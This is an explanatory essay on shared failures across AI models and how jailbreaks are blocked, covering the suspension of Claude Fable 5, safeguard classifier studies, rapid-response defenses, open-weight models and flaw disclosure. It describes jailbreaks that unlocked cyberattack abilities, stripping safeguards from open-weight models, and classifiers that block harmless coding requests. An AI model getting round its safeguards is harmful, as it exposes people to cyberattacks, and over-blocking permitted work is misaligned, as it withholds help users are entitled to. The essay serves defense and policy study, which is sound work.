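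Kim and colleagues simulated how errors shared between language models could affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so shared error may not explain the whole gap.

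Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by having 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defense program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used models from several companies to produce 48 working programs in three programming languages, and ran each program on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

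Faulty programs often failed in the same way even when the AI agents that wrote them came from different vendors. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Much of this overlap came from one geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Human programmers also had trouble with the geometry in 1986, so a shared model can't be the only reason for the overlap, and some parts of the task are hard or ambiguous for everyone.

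Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why hiring a second vendor to check the first may help less than expected. Let *b* be the chance that one model makes a mistake on a given task, and *t* the chance that another model fails to catch it. The share of tasks that end in an undetected mistake is the average of *b* times the average of *t*, plus their covariance, which is positive if the same tasks are hard for both models. Suppose *b* and *t* each average 10%. If they were independent, 1% of tasks would end in an undetected mistake. If both models fail only on the same half of the tasks, and each fails 20% of the time on those, the share is 2%. Models from different vendors are likely to share some of these hard tasks if they were trained on much the same public text.

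Diversity can still be worth having. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of their programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the first compares voting with an average program and the second with the best model. In the software experiment, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so no vote could have improved on them.

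These failures are evidence of monoculture, but they are closer to Schneier's floods than to class breaks, because nobody has devised an attack to repeat. They also aren't good evidence that models share jailbreaks. Models' mistakes grow more alike as capability rises, but Davies found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks.

An attacker can still exploit a shared mistake that rarely causes failures. The programs in the software experiment failed together on 429 inputs in a million, which would be rare if inputs arrived at random. But someone who knew about the error with the circles could choose one of those inputs every time.

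## Can a class break in an AI model be repaired?

A hotel has to repair its locks one door at a time, and many users never install software patches. A hosted model avoids both problems. The provider can retrain it, put a new filter in front of it or switch it off, and every customer gets the change at once. An open-weight model is harder to repair than a lock, because the developer doesn't know where all the copies are.

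Central control has its own cost, which became clear in June 2026 when the US government objected to a jailbreak of one hosted model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for cyber defense. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

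Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The messages first failed at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that such a finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

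The government did not publish its order. Its side comes mainly from an unnamed senior official in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that in their first call officials gave no details and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

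The public evidence on severity favors Anthropic, although much of it comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to show how one flaw could be exploited, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic later drafted a severity scale that places a jailbreak with no capability gain at level 0.

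Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, read the report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar view. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model had done ordinary defensive work, helping to fix flawed code and test the fixes. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic wasn't paying her. But she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so few people could check either side's account.

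The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. To stop the reported technique, Anthropic had added a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that blocks dangerous requests or answers. It also promised to give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

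Another claim about Fable 5, unrelated to Amazon's report, circulated at the same time. Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have got around the model's restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's response, which was that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, and that overcoming the model's own refusals did not disable the separate classifiers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks had been "bypassed within days", and readers took this to mean Pliny's claim. One of them, Matthias Urlichs, doubted that it mattered much, because hardly anyone else has Pliny's skill.

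The response to the Fable 5 jailbreak took the model away from every customer on the same evening, although Anthropic knew of no harm from the jailbreak. In Schneier's account of a class break, it is the attack that reaches everyone at once. Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, asked why anyone would build a business on something that could be taken away in 90 minutes, and recommended running software on one's own premises. Fortune (2026) reported that fear of sudden shutdowns was making downloadable Chinese models more attractive. If so, a shutdown meant to contain one jailbreak could push customers towards models that nobody can repair centrally.

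### Blocking a jailbreak

Developers respond to a jailbreak by training the model further or adding safeguard classifiers, which usually lower the attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. There is usually no wrong line of code to correct, because the model's behavior comes from billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand. In ordinary software, a programmer who finds a wrong line can correct it, and the attack that depended on it stops working wherever people install the correction.

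Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would make the model worse for defenders, and complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" after Fable 5 returned.

Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still produces nothing dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got only slightly past them. This approach follows Schneier's advice to assume that breaks will happen, but it also blocks people with legitimate requests.

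Two studies by Anthropic's own researchers show more clearly how well such classifiers work. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had a language model generate examples from the list, then used the examples to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

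Human testers attacked only an early prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 testers, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing, nobody got all ten answered, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

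A later version was practical, but it was tested only against automated attacks. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts to get help with chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Nobody has shown that a single version of the 2025 system could both resist human attackers as well as the prototype did and refuse as few ordinary conversations as the later version did.

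During the human tests, one report looked like a complete success, but a programming error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it. This was an ordinary bug that a programmer could fix.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found weaknesses in the 2025 design and tried three replacements. The first judges each answer together with the prompt that led to it. The second adds a classifier that needs little compute, which screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The final system screens with a "probe", a classifier that needs very little compute because it uses the protected model's internal activity. Testers again tried to get forbidden answers, this time to eight questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would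 give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Rate per 198,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 3.7 |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Cheap screening added | 569,000 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 1.0 |

In about 1,700 hours of testing, testers found one high-risk jailbreak in the final system and no universal one. These numbers are too small to show clearly that it is more secure than the 2025 design. If it were exactly as weak, and attempts were independent, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The evidence that it is more efficient is much stronger. In a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, and it needed only 3.5% of the extra computing that the 2025 design did.

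The results also depend on who does the testing. Testers in the bounty programme found no jailbreak of the third design that got full answers to every question, but experts outside the programme found universal ones, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Fast repairs and slow ones

Another approach is to accept that jailbreaks will get through and to respond quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six families of jailbreaks and three models, including GPT-4o. The defenders saw one successful example from each family. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks, which the defenders used to retrain a classifier that checks prompts. The success rate of new attacks from the same families fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants of a kind the classifier had not seen, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

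The gap between those two figures matters because attackers are likely to change a method once it stops working. Peng and colleagues prepared their variants in advance, rather than adapting them to the new defense as a determined attacker would. Someone also has to notice the first successful attack, and the attacker keeps any answers obtained before the repair. Rapid response therefore works better against crimes that require weeks of help from the model than against those that require one good answer.

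Google's bug bounty programme for AI excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, as SecurityWeek reported in *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. According to Google, fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, arguing that defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

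Both positions are partly right. Peng and colleagues quickly blocked whole families of jailbreaks, but they left the underlying weakness in place, and removing it may well take years. Work on the weakness should continue, and in the meantime companies should still accept reports of jailbreaks they could block this week.

### Copies that nobody can recall

When the developer of an open-weight model releases a corrected version, the old copies still work. Fixing a prompt injection vulnerability resembles ordinary patching, because a company whose email assistant is vulnerable wants the fix and can install the new version, add its own filter or change models. But an attacker who wants help with malware will keep the old version, no matter how many honest users update.

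Attackers may not need a jailbreak. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars to spend on computing can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards.

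The committees also warned that such models would be hard to remove once widely used. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarized the warning as saying that removal could take several years and billions of dollars. The committees based this on telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which a House committee called a threat in 2012 and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. But they also said that replacing AI models can take "months of work".

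These estimates probably describe different tasks. A company that knows which model it uses might replace it in months. Finding every copy in the economy could take far longer, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without revealing where it came from. Removal may be harder than the comparison with Huawei suggests, since eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* pointed out that downloaded models don't pass through a port of entry where officials could stop them.

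The same property protects people who run downloaded models. Fortune reported signs that Chinese officials were debating whether to block foreigners from the country's most advanced models. Such a block could keep foreigners from getting future models, but it wouldn't switch off copies they had already downloaded.

### Is diversity a remedy?

Customers who could switch to another model lost less when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message Willison's script received suggested one of them. Using a second provider would also have protected customers against an order covering all of Anthropic's models.

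Model diversity is less useful against attacks. If a company splits its email assistants between two models that share no weaknesses, a prompt injection that works on one model can't compromise every assistant, but the company has to test, filter and update both models. Diversity helps even less against jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable model.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on whether they need to get past either of two systems or both. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, independently. If the filters protect separate products and an attacker tries both, the chance of getting through at least one is 19%. If both filters protect the same product, the chance of getting past both is 1%.

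Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for combining different kinds of filter. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human jailbreak attempts, the errors of their probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers, even though all had learned from much the same data. Combining the probe with a text classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining two text classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers tuned each combination on the same attacks they used to test it, but an equal mix of probe and classifier did nearly as well.

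A provider can add this kind of diversity to a hosted model without customers having to split among several vendors. It doesn't help with open-weight models, because anyone running a copy can leave out the filters.

### Warning the other vendors

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company has to repair its own model, which it can't do until it knows about the flaw. Longpre and Appel warned in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025) that researchers often keep quiet about flaws or tell only one developer, even though other systems often have the same flaw. They proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected.

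Confidentiality terms make this harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to disclose their findings. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It isn't clear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. The agreements keep dangerous methods out of public view while a company works on a fix, but if they also bar participants from warning other companies, those companies' models can stay exposed for longer.

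Three other developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (which makes Grok), exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since biological and chemical weapons are hardly a smaller risk.

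They want an independent clearing house to do this for the whole industry. It would grade each report by a common standard, tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give developers a limited time to respond before the researcher publishes. It would also publish how long each model's fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process.

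FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to respond. The center's 2025 notice about two jailbreaks affecting most of the industry included a reply from only one company. A known jailbreak can also go unrepaired, like the old one that still worked on DeepSeek's newer model.

A limited period of secrecy also works only if all the affected developers can finish their repairs before it ends. If one of the models has open weights, its old copies will still be vulnerable no matter when the researcher publishes. The clearing house would then have to either keep the method secret indefinitely or release it while some models are still vulnerable.
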